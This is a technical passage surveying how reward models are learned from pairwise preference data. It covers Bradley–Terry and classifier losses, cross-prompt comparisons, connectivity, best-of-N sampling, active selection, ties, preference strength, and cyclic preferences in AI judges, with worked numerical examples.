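Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict win probabilities, because any increasing function of the true reward puts responses in the right order, which is enough to pick the best one. This is correct for best-of-n selection, which needs the right order only within each prompt. KL-regularised training also depends on the size of the margins. In the earlier example, doubling them raised response A's share from 73% to 93%.

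If order is all that matters, an ordinary classification loss can replace the Bradley–Terry loss. Every winner gets the label 1 and every loser the label 0. The classifier learns to predict the label from one response alone, and its predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. The classifier therefore estimates a response's chance of beating a typical opponent rather than a particular one.

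The classifier also sets an offset for each prompt, although the comparisons provide no evidence about what it should be. Each same-prompt pair has one winner and one loser, so half the training responses to any prompt are winners. A well-fitted classifier therefore predicts an average win rate of 50% for every prompt, whether the responses are all excellent or all terrible. Similarly, the penalty in the previous section gave two unconnected groups the same average score.

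Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning, to write responses to about 42,000 prompts from each of HH-RLHF's two parts, helpful and harmless. An existing reward model, which they called the golden model, judged the responses in place of a human. They made it choose wrongly sometimes, most often when two responses had similar scores. They trained small reward models on 5,000 to 40,000 of these judgments. Each small model then picked the best of 500 responses to each of about 2,300 test prompts per dataset, and the golden model scored the picks.

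The classifiers generally beat the Bradley–Terry models when about 30% of the labels were wrong, but did worse when fewer than 10% were. The researchers' explanation is that the chance of beating a typical opponent varies less than the chance of beating a particular one, so it is easier to learn from noisy labels.

These results make the classifier a serious option for best-of-n selection with unreliable judges. They don't show that it works as well for KL-regularised training, which the researchers didn't test because of the compute it requires. Their theoretical guarantee for order doesn't cover the noisy case either, because it requires a model to agree with more than 85% of the labels. When 30% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model agrees with only 70%.

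### Comparing responses to different prompts

Asking judges to compare responses to different prompts is the direct way to determine the offsets. The Bradley–Terry loss works unchanged, because the network can score any two texts and the loss uses only the difference between their scores.

In one set of runs, Sun and colleagues drew both responses at random from the whole dataset, so the two usually answered different prompts. The main test used 40,000 comparisons with 28–30% of labels wrong. Reward models trained on these cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses than models trained on same-prompt comparisons, across both datasets, the six language models and three training methods. A longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), reports the same advantage on two more datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

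This is surprising at first, because the test was best-of-500 selection, where offsets cancel. The researchers attribute the gain to more accurate labels. One model's responses to one prompt are often about equally good, which makes the judge's choice close to a coin flip. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more. If margins follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the judge labels 67.5% of pairs correctly. With a standard deviation of 2 logits, the figure is 77.8%. (The paper attaches these percentages to the spread of individual scores, but they match the spread of margins.)

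Two further tests support this explanation. The researchers ranked ten responses per prompt and built same-prompt pairs from either the middle two or the best and worst. Same-prompt training on the middle pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped much more there than they did with the best and worst pairs. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had margins close to those of the middle pairs, so ordinary datasets probably have the same weakness.

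The main reason for caution is that the judge was simulated. The golden model scores every response, so every cross-prompt comparison has a right answer by construction. Developers usually train such models on same-prompt pairs, which leaves the offsets between prompts arbitrary, and the new reward models learned to copy those offsets. A person choosing between a correct tax answer and a good poem may have no stable opinion, or may simply prefer one kind of request. Human labels could then be less accurate across prompts than within them. The experiments show what cross-prompt comparisons could add if judges can make them reliably, but whether people can do so still has to be tested.

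### Measuring how well the features connect

Most datasets have no cross-prompt comparisons, so a model's performance on new prompts depends on how well the shared features tie the training pairs to them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a connectivity degree:

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,\,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test prompts}}\,\text{Var}_{y}\big[f(x,y) - g(x,y)\big]}$$

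Here $f$ and $g$ are any two reward functions that the model could represent, and $\Delta f$ is the margin that $f$ gives to a pair. The numerator measures how much the two functions disagree about the training pairs, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about responses to the same test prompt. A low value means that two functions can almost agree on the training pairs and still rank test responses differently. The training average uses the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair is compared, regardless of which response wins.

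Offsets do not affect this measure. If $f$ and $g$ differ only by an offset, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the definition excludes such pairs. A high connectivity degree therefore does not indicate whether rewards are comparable across prompts.

When a single prompt has $m$ responses, each with its own score, the connectivity degree is $m$ times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian from the previous section, with the comparison counts divided by their total. For the eight responses in that section, it is 2.3 for the complete graph and 0.17 for the chain. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the connectivity degree is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. Isolated pairs can then have good connectivity, as long as the differences between their embeddings cover every direction that matters in the test.

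Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the test margins is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}} \cdot \frac{1}{c_B}\left(\text{complexity of the model} + M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $c_B$ and $M_B$ depend on the largest reward allowed. The bound assumes that some reward function in the model's range fits the true preferences; otherwise there is an extra error that more data can't remove. Halving the connectivity doubles the bound. But $1/c_B$ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards and exceeds 20,000 once margins can reach 10. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for predicting an actual error.

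A model ranks two responses correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin, the difference between their scores, is smaller than the true margin. Accuracy therefore depends on connectivity and the size of the margins, and the researchers varied each in small simulations. Sixteen items served as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network defined the true scores. Spacing those scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy substantially when comparisons were few. The improvement was largest for pairs whose scores had been closest together, and it shrank with more data.

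The researchers varied connectivity by changing how they drew the losing responses. Losers that were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good gave low connectivity and poor accuracy. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, which makes sense for a worst-case measure. Choosing the losers to maximise connectivity raised accuracy when the true margins were already large, but made little difference when they were small. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), covered in the next section, applies the same measure to pairs chosen from larger batches of responses.

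### Four datasets, one test

Pukdee and colleagues also tried the measure on real data. For each of four datasets, they trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs, using a weighted sum of the values in Llama 3.1 8B embeddings. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, SHP comes from Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had labeled.

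| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety-heavy datasets despite smaller margins, which the researchers attribute to its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback beat SHP despite lower connectivity, which they attribute to its larger margins. This fits the theory, but two factors can account for almost any ordering of four datasets. The rank correlation between connectivity and accuracy is 0.6, and with only four datasets, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in five. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy, although the accuracy difference is small enough to be noise. UltraFeedback also supplied the test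 pairs, so it would probably have come first regardless of connectivity or margins.

Connectivity also does not depend on which response won. Reversing every label in a dataset would leave connectivity unchanged, but a model trained on the reversed labels would get most test pairs wrong. Some of the gap between the safety-heavy datasets and UltraFeedback could therefore come from judges applying different standards rather than from weak links between prompts.

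## How do the choice of pairs and the form of labels change the learned reward?

The four datasets in the last test differ in both their judges and how their pairs were formed. How a developer forms the pairs affects the size of the learned margins, even when the judge makes no mistakes.

### Scores from two sources

Suppose a developer draws the winner of each pair, called the chosen response, from one source and the loser, called the rejected response, from another. The draws are independent, so the chosen response gives no hint of which rejected response will come with it. Let $p_+(y)$ be the probability that the first source produces response $y$, and $p_-(y)$ the probability that the second does. The pair "A chosen, B rejected" then has probability $p_+(A)\,p_-(B)$, and the reverse has probability $p_+(B)\,p_-(A)$. When A and B appear together, the odds that A is the chosen one are

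$$\frac{p_+(A)\,p_-(B)}{p_+(B)\,p_-(A)} = \frac{p_+(A)/p_-(A)}{p_+(B)/p_-(B)}$$

The Bradley–Terry margin is the logarithm of these odds. Apart from the per-prompt offset, the score of a response is therefore

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

Pukdee and colleagues prove this result, so the sampling scheme helps set the reward scale. Some developers take chosen responses from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model. If the strong model opens with a friendly greeting three times as often as the weak one, a greeting adds log 3, or about 1.1 logits, to the reward of an otherwise identical response, even though no judge said they liked greetings.

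In ordinary preference data, one model writes both responses and a judge picks between them. A reward margin of 1.1 then means the judge would pick the better response three times out of four, so the scale of the rewards comes from how inconsistently the judge chooses.

Editing one response into the other breaks the independence completely, because each draft determines its own revision. Revision 1 is compared with draft 1 but never with draft 2. If the developer also labels every revision as the winner, no draft wins, and no finite scores can reproduce the results. Training still produces finite rewards, but their size depends on the network's limits and on when training stops. Pukdee and colleagues therefore warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for such data.

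Edited pairs give clean evidence about the editor's changes because the two texts are otherwise identical. But if editors always lengthen a text while correcting it, it is impossible to tell from the pairs whether the revision is preferred for its length or its accuracy. Having a judge label the pairs afterwards, without knowing which text is the revision, would help make the margins meaningful.

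When no scores can reproduce the true preferences, training minimises the average mismatch between predicted and true win probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it occurs. This improves predictions for common pairs even when it makes predictions for rare pairs worse. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues where no scores could reproduce the true preferences, the predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points when the Bradley–Terry model was correct.

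### Best-of-N data

Best-of-N sampling can also supply training pairs. The chosen response is the one the judge ranks highest among N responses to a prompt, and the rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the others. When N is 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (May 2026) starts with a simpler case, where the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same model, independent of the batch. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one draw is no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it is strictly worse. All N draws are no better than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$, so $y$ is the best of the batch with probability

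$$P_{\text{best}}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

The log-ratio result then gives the score $\log\big(P_{\text{best}}(y)/P_{\text{base}}(y)\big)$, where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the model's own probability of writing $y$.

Take ten equally likely responses and N = 4. The probability of each being the best of the batch, and its score, are as follows:

| Response | Probability of being best of four | Score |
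|---|---|---|
| Best | 34.39% | 1.24 |
| Second best | 24.65% | 0.90 |
| Second worst | 0.15% | −4.20 |
| Worst | 0.01% | −6.91 |

The top two responses are 0.33 logits apart and the bottom two are 2.71 apart, although both pairs differ by one rank. The judge always picks the true best, so the unevenness comes entirely from the sampling. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a second, independent batch of four, the gap is 3.04 logits for both the top two and the bottom two, and 1.20 for the middle two.

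Changing N also changes how aggressive the training is, even with the same judge and the same $\beta$ in the KL-regularised formula. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model generated the batches. The starting probability $P_{\text{base}}$ then cancels, and the ideal trained model produces each response with probability $P_{\text{best}}$. It produces the best response 34% of the time when N is 4 and 81% of the time when N is 16.

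In practice, both responses usually come from the same batch, so the chosen one is always better. As with edited pairs, no finite scores then fit the data exactly. The paper proves that if the model's rewards can't exceed a fixed limit, the learned margins approach those of the independent version as N grows. The average squared difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected response is picked at random, and exponentially when it is the worst in the batch. But this average covers only the pairs in the training data, and with a large N most of those include a response from the very top. The guarantee is therefore weakest for ordinary pairs and barely constrains margins between poor responses.

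### What a larger batch gains and loses

With an independent rejected response, the margin between $y$ and $y'$ is

$$N \log \frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + \text{a term that stays bounded as } N \text{ grows}$$

so margins grow roughly in proportion to N, which makes pairs easier to rank correctly.

As N grows, the chosen responses cluster at the top of the range. In the ten-response example, the share of pairs with both responses from the bottom half falls from 11% when N is 2 to 2.8% when N is 4, and to fewer than one in 100,000 when N is 16. When N is 16, the model should put the bottom two responses 11 logits apart, but those two almost never appear in the same pair.

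The table shows the connectivity degree under the two practical schemes for the same ten responses, each with its own score. The margins are from the independent version.

| N | Margin, top two | Margin, bottom two | Connectivity, random rejected | Connectivity, worst rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 2.71 | 1.44 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.65 | 11.09 | 1.14 | 0.003 |

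If the rejected response is chosen at random, the comparison graph turns into a star around the best response, and connectivity never falls below 1.11. If the rejected response is the worst one, the graph shrinks towards a single edge between the best and the worst, and the responses in between are almost unconnected. The paper describes connectivity as exponentially small in N, but its upper bound for an independently chosen rejected response contains a term that doesn't shrink, which fits the minimum of 1.11 in this example. Comparisons with the best response are also one-sided, so they carry little information, as with the weak baseline earlier.

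The paper tested the trade-off on simulated data with 16 items and an independent rejected response. Larger batches were more accurate when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8.

The researchers did not find this crossover on UltraFeedback prompts, where Llama 3.1 8B wrote the responses and an existing reward model picked the best ones. Larger batches helped when there were few pairs, and smaller batches caught up but did not overtake them as the number of pairs grew. Using the worst response as the rejected one worked better than using a random response on small datasets, and about equally well on large ones. The researchers suggest that connectivity mattered less because the test pairs did not cover all responses evenly.

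The paper recommends a large N, the number of responses from which the judge picks the best, when preference labels are scarce and a small N when they are cheap. On UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but this is a fourfold saving only if each pair counts as one label. A judge who compares two responses at a time needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N, which comes to 30,720 for the large batches and 8,192 for the small ones. The paper gives the number of comparisons as $\log_2 N$, which is actually the number of rounds in a knockout. The large batches also require generating twice as many responses. They save labour only if the judge can pick a winner at a glance, as may be possible with images.

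### Which other responses are in the batch?

The margin between two responses also depends on how often the model produces responses that rank between them. Suppose we add ten responses between the example's best and second-best, each as likely as the others. With N still at 4, the margin between the original two rises from 0.33 to 2.49, although neither has changed.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* therefore recommends sampling heavily between the responses that the reward model most needs to tell apart. To test this, the researchers varied how often responses from a chosen quality band appeared, then trained reward models on 512 pairs with N = 4.

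On the safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, including more low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement. Including fewer middling responses helped on grade-school maths, and including fewer middle-to-high-scoring responses helped on UltraFeedback. The maths result fits poorly with the rule, which seems to recommend more near-correct solutions. The researchers point out that the model's responses already scored about as high as the correct answers in the test, so removing middling ones isn't comparable to removing them for a weaker model. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact. Including more high-scoring responses reduced accuracy on all three datasets, so avoiding batches filled with them is a simpler and safer lesson.

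### Choosing the next pair

Developers who collect labels gradually can use earlier results to choose the next pair, which is called active selection. A comparison with win probability $p$ carries information $p(1-p)$, so evenly matched pairs seem the obvious choice. But existing uncertainty matters too. If a margin has variance $v$, one more comparison reduces it to roughly

$$\frac{v}{1 + v\,p(1-p)}$$

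After 40 comparisons between two equal responses, the variance $v$ is 0.1, and another comparison reduces it by only 2%. For a new response with a variance of 4 and a predicted 10% chance of winning, one comparison reduces the variance by 26%, even though the pair looks mismatched.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of choosing pairs in simulations with 5 to 25 items. A Bayesian model keeps a range of plausible scores for each item, which shows where uncertainty remains. Entropy selection, which chooses the pair with the most uncertain outcome, recovered the ranking best when the noise in each judgment was up to a third of the spread in quality. When the noise was two-thirds of the spread, choosing the pair expected to most increase the spread of the scores relative to their uncertainty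 recovered the ranking better, but entropy selection still gave better estimates of each item's chance of holding each rank.

With 15 items and 450 comparisons, entropy selection left about half of the possible pairs uncompared. This violates the condition in the method's convergence proof that every pair must keep recurring. Choosing 20% of pairs at random raised coverage from 49% to 72% without reducing accuracy. Entropy selection alone did just as well, as expected, because scores can be estimated from a well-connected graph of comparisons that doesn't include every pair.

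The researchers also replaced some results with coin tosses. With ten items and 100 comparisons at moderate noise, replacing 30% of the results left the typical ranking error unchanged, with two of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. The researchers suggest that mixing in coin tosses could reduce the number of human judgments needed. A coin toss adds no information, so the test mainly shows that 100 comparisons were more than the ranking needed. The test also measured only the order of the items. If 30% of results are random, a true win rate of 90% looks like 78%, and the fitted margin falls from 2.20 to 1.27 logits. A reward model trained on such data could rank responses correctly and still give KL-regularised training rewards on the wrong scale.

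The best pairs for training a reward model separate features that usually occur together. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds to test this. In one, an agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If successful agents stop at the goal, a reward model may learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. Comparing these agents with one that stops elsewhere would expose the mistake.

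Choosing individual pairs by expected information gain often did no better than the ordinary method. In the simplest world, it earned an average return of 7.3, compared with 12.9 for the ordinary method and 18.1 for inserting each new example into a sorted list. Placing an example in the list takes only a few questions, and its position then implies a preference between it and every other example there. But one wrong answer can produce many wrong preferences, and the researchers kept the noise low. They also ran each method only five times, so the evidence is modest.

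### High reliability from coin tosses

Active selection can also make scores look more trustworthy than they are. In education, where examiners compare essays instead of marking them, the usual check is scale separation reliability:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the scores} - \text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

A reliability value near 1 should mean that almost all the spread in scores reflects real differences between essays. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing, which favours essays of similar estimated quality, can substantially inflate this value, producing figures above 0.8 even from random data.

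For example, suppose coin tosses decide every comparison among eight essays. Four win in the first round and four lose. In the second round, winners meet winners and losers meet losers. The first-round winners have won every comparison between the two groups, so the data fail the Zermelo–Ford condition and the fitted gap between the groups is infinite, even though only luck separates them. A penalty would make the gap finite without removing it. Random pairing would soon add more comparisons between the groups, but adaptive pairing makes them unlikely because the estimated scores are already far apart.

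Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a similar ratio based on Bayesian uncertainty, and show that it rises as the ranking improves for items with real differences. This doesn't rule out an inflated ratio when the items don't differ. The ratio is also a poor check on their separation rule, because the rule chooses pairs to raise it.

A safer check uses pairs that the selection algorithm did not choose. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes a study in which Bramley and Vitello had two separate groups of examiners judge the same 150 school essays, one using adaptive pairs and the other random pairs. An AI developer could similarly set aside a random sample of pairs and measure how well the scores predict the judgments of those pairs.

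### More votes or more pairs?

A labelling budget can buy several votes on each pair or single votes on more pairs. In the earlier example with two groups of four responses, spreading the linking comparisons over several pairs gave a smaller error than repeating one pair. The same applies to a reward model that uses a weighted sum of features, because four different pairs can measure four combinations of weights, while four votes on one pair all measure the same combination.

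Repeated votes make each label more accurate. If a judge is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three votes is right 78% of the time. But this takes three times as many votes per pair, and a majority label treats a 2–1 vote the same as a 3–0 vote. Entering each vote as a separate comparison keeps that difference. For fitting scores, new pairs are therefore usually a better use of the budget, unless responses are expensive to generate. Repeated votes are still needed to measure how consistent the judgments are, although a split vote may reflect different tastes among raters rather than a small difference in quality.

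### Ties

Suppose A beats B 40 times, loses 20 times and ties 40 times. Counting each tie as half a win gives 60 wins to 40, a margin of 0.41 logits. Dropping the ties leaves 40 wins to 20, a margin of 0.69 logits, which is about 70% larger.

Half-wins pull two scores together, which is reasonable if a tie means that the responses are about equally good. It is less reasonable if the judge was careless or did not understand the question. R. R. Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives ties a probability of their own. With strengths $\gamma = e^s$, the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

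$$\gamma_A \; : \; \nu\sqrt{\gamma_A \gamma_B} \; : \; \gamma_B$$

for a win by A, a tie and a win by B, where $\nu$ measures how readily the judge declares ties. In this example, the margin is 0.69 and $\nu$ is 1.41. For a single pair, the margin is the same as when the ties are dropped. With many pairs and a shared $\nu$, however, frequent ties are evidence that two scores are close.

### How strong is the preference?

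With one vote per pair, the observed win rate is always 0% or 100%, so it can't distinguish a slight preference from an overwhelming one. Even four votes are a coarse measure, because a 3–1 split gives an estimated margin of 1.1 logits and a 4–0 split gives an infinite one. A reward model has to infer the strength of a preference from the results of similar pairs.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds outside evidence of how strong each preference is, such as how quickly the rater answered. Raters work at different speeds, so a two-second answer may be quick for one and slow for another. The method therefore groups comparisons, for example by rater, and uses the evidence only to rank preference strength within each group.

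It ranks the comparisons in a group from strongest to weakest and places an anchor with a fixed score of zero at the end. Training then makes this ranking as probable as possible. For two comparisons with margins $m_1$ and $m_2$, where the first preference is the stronger, the probability is

$$\frac{e^{m_1}}{e^{m_1} + e^{m_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{m_2}}{e^{m_2} + 1}$$

If the stronger preference has a margin of 2 and the weaker one has a margin of 0.5, the ranking has a probability of 46%. Swapping the margins reduces this to 14%, even though each winner still scores higher than its loser. The loss therefore encourages larger margins for stronger preferences. When a group has only one comparison, the loss becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the same training run can include data without any strength signal.

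In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the ordinary method with 61–83% of the data. The MultiPref dataset has four human judgments per comparison. Ranking its comparisons by how far the raters agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. This ranking also matched the ordinary method's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. Random strength rankings gave no such gain on RewardBench 2, so the improvement depended on real information about strength.

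The method uses fewer pairs but doesn't save votes, because measuring agreement took four judgments per pair. With only one vote per pair, a developer would have to rely on other signals, which did much worse. Response times didn't help, possibly because raters also had to fill in reasons and other details. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The method also discards ties, although Kaufmann and colleagues note that a tie could be evidence of a small difference.

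## What happens when preferences run in circles?

Every method described so far fits scores to the judge's preferences. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no scores can reproduce those preferences, and more comparisons won't help. The software still returns scores, but they depend on how often the judge compared each pair.

### What Bradley–Terry assumes

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Three increasingly strict assumptions say different things about A and C:

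| Assumption | What it requires | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | A wins at least half the time | At least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | A wins at least as often as in the more one-sided of the other two pairs | At least 70% |
| Bradley–Terry | The odds multiply | Exactly 84.5% |

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) points out that strong stochastic transitivity holds in any model that gives each item a score, adds independent noise from the same distribution to the two scores being compared, and picks the higher total. Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry both do this. Bradley–Terry also fixes the exact win rate for any two scores, so preferences can violate Bradley–Terry without running in a circle.

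*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a comparison of 20 language models. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time. Both kinds of transitivity hold, but given the first two results, Bradley–Terry would predict 68% for the third.

### A worked cycle

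Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the judge compares each pair 100 times, every response wins 70 comparisons against one opponent and 30 against the other. The win totals are equal, so the scores are equal and every predicted win rate is 50%.

Suppose instead that the judge compares A with B 100 times, B with C 100 times, and A with C only 10 times. A wins 73 of its 110 comparisons, B wins 100 of its 200, and C wins 37 of its 110. The best-fitting scores put A 0.63 logits above B and B 0.63 above C, so A is 1.26 above C.

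| Pair | True win rate | Predicted, equal counts | Predicted, counts of 100, 100 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| A over C | 30% | 50% | 78% |

The judge's preferences are the same in both cases. B would come first and A last if A and B were the rarely compared pair, and C would come first and B last if B and C were.

As the previous section noted, training finds the closest fit that scores allow, weighting each pair by how often the judge compared it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, it minimises

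$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} (\text{share of comparisons}) \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{true win rate} \,\|\, \text{predicted win rate})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between two win-or-lose probabilities. In the example, equal scores would give a mismatch of 0.082 per comparison, or 17.3 over all 210. The fitted scores give only 0.005 per comparison on the two common pairs and 0.52 on the rare one, for a total of 6.2. A large error on ten comparisons costs less than moderate errors on two hundred.

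The usual standard error does not show whether preferences run in circles. With a hundred times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the margin between A and C would still be 1.26 logits, but its standard error would fall from 0.28 to 0.03.

The same thing happened in the earlier simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, where no scores could reproduce the true win rates. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the typical gap between the learned scores and the best-fitting ones fell from 0.25 to 0.07. But the average error in the predicted win rates fell by only 35%, compared with 60% when the Bradley–Terry model was correct. Scores can therefore converge to the best fit even when the model is wrong.

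### Separating out the cyclic part

HodgeRank, a method that Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim and colleagues published in 2011, measures how much of the data scores can't express. It takes its name from the Hodge decomposition in mathematics. With $y_{ij}$ for the logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats $j$, it writes

$$y_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + c_{ij}$$

and chooses the scores that make $\sum n_{ij}\,c_{ij}^2$ as small as possible, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons. The remainder, $c$, is the cyclic part. It runs around loops in the comparison graph and gives no item a net advantage.

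For three items with equal counts, the calculation adds the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, then divides the sum by three. The first two rows below show the two sets of results from the first section that had the same win totals and therefore the same Bradley–Terry scores.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Cyclic part per pair, in logits | Cyclic share of the squared log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
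| 80% | 70% | 90% | 0.01 | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 0.73 | 19% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.85 | 100% |

The second row has a substantial cyclic part but no cycle, because A still beats both others. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) notes that preferences become intransitive only when the cyclic part dominates the part that scores can express.

Sampling error also produces a cyclic part. In the second row, the log-odds around the loop add up to 2.20. With ten comparisons per pair, the standard error of that sum is 1.54, so chance could easily explain it. With 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error would be 0.49, and chance would be unlikely to explain it.

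The diagnostic can detect cycles only if the comparison graph contains loops. In a chain, a star or a set of isolated pairs, some set of scores reproduces any win rates exactly, so the cyclic part is always zero. The star therefore can't reveal intransitivity, even though it did well in the earlier analysis of connectivity. A developer who wants to check for cycles has to complete some triangles by comparing all three pairs among three items.

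### Testing a leaderboard

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a formal test of whether the misfit is larger than chance would produce. It applies to models that turn score differences into win rates through a fixed curve, including Thurstone's and Bradley–Terry. They fit scores to half the comparisons and measure how far the predictions are from the win rates in the other half, correcting for sampling error. They then simulate data from the model, and reject the model if the real misfit exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. With $k$ comparisons of every pair among $n$ items, the smallest typical error that any such test can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$.

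Makur and Singh applied the test to people's votes on the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, splitting the data many times. About 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold for small groups of the most-compared models, rising to about 60% for 21 models. They suggest rating models in groups of about nine.

These figures don't measure cycles. The test treats "X shown first, Y second" and the reverse as separate win rates, which the models require to be consistent. Voters who favoured the first response would therefore make a model fail even if their preferences were otherwise transitive. The test also becomes more sensitive as the number of models grows, which may explain part of the increase.

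### How often AI judges produce cycles

Some cycles are inevitable when a judge gives one verdict per pair. Deciding each pair by coin toss produces a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Even a judge who follows Bradley–Terry exactly, with win rates of 70%, 70% and 84.5%, produces a cycle in 15% of triples.

Xu and colleagues used two OpenAI models, both now outdated, as judges to compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for language models. They chose four trios of language models with different gaps in quality, and averaged each judge's preferences over both orders of the answers.

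In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three AI judges to choose between long answers to the same question and took the majority choice from three runs.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* at nearly equal length. Four AI judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders, with the article placed either before or after them. The researchers counted cycles only in triples where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for each of the three pairs.

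| Study | Judge | Triples with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four judges, two layouts | 0–1.7% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles was close to what random choices would produce. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was lowest when the quality gaps were clear and highest when all three models were similar. The rates in the middle rows may be inflated, because Jahan and colleagues class a triple as untestable when one answer wins the first two comparisons. Such a triple can't contain a cycle, so leaving it out raises the rate.

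Cycles largely disappear when the scored items are whole language models rather than single responses. Xu and colleagues found none among their 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, even though its verdicts on individual instructions sometimes formed cycles, probably because transitive results far outnumbered the cyclic ones.

More capable models may also produce fewer cycles. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose which of two questions to answer. The correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured the option in one position. The models were choosing between tasks, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

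### How much is due to presentation order?

Presentation order can create a cycle by itself. Suppose a judge always picks the response shown first. If it sees A before B, B before C and C before A, its choices form a cycle, even if the three responses are identical.

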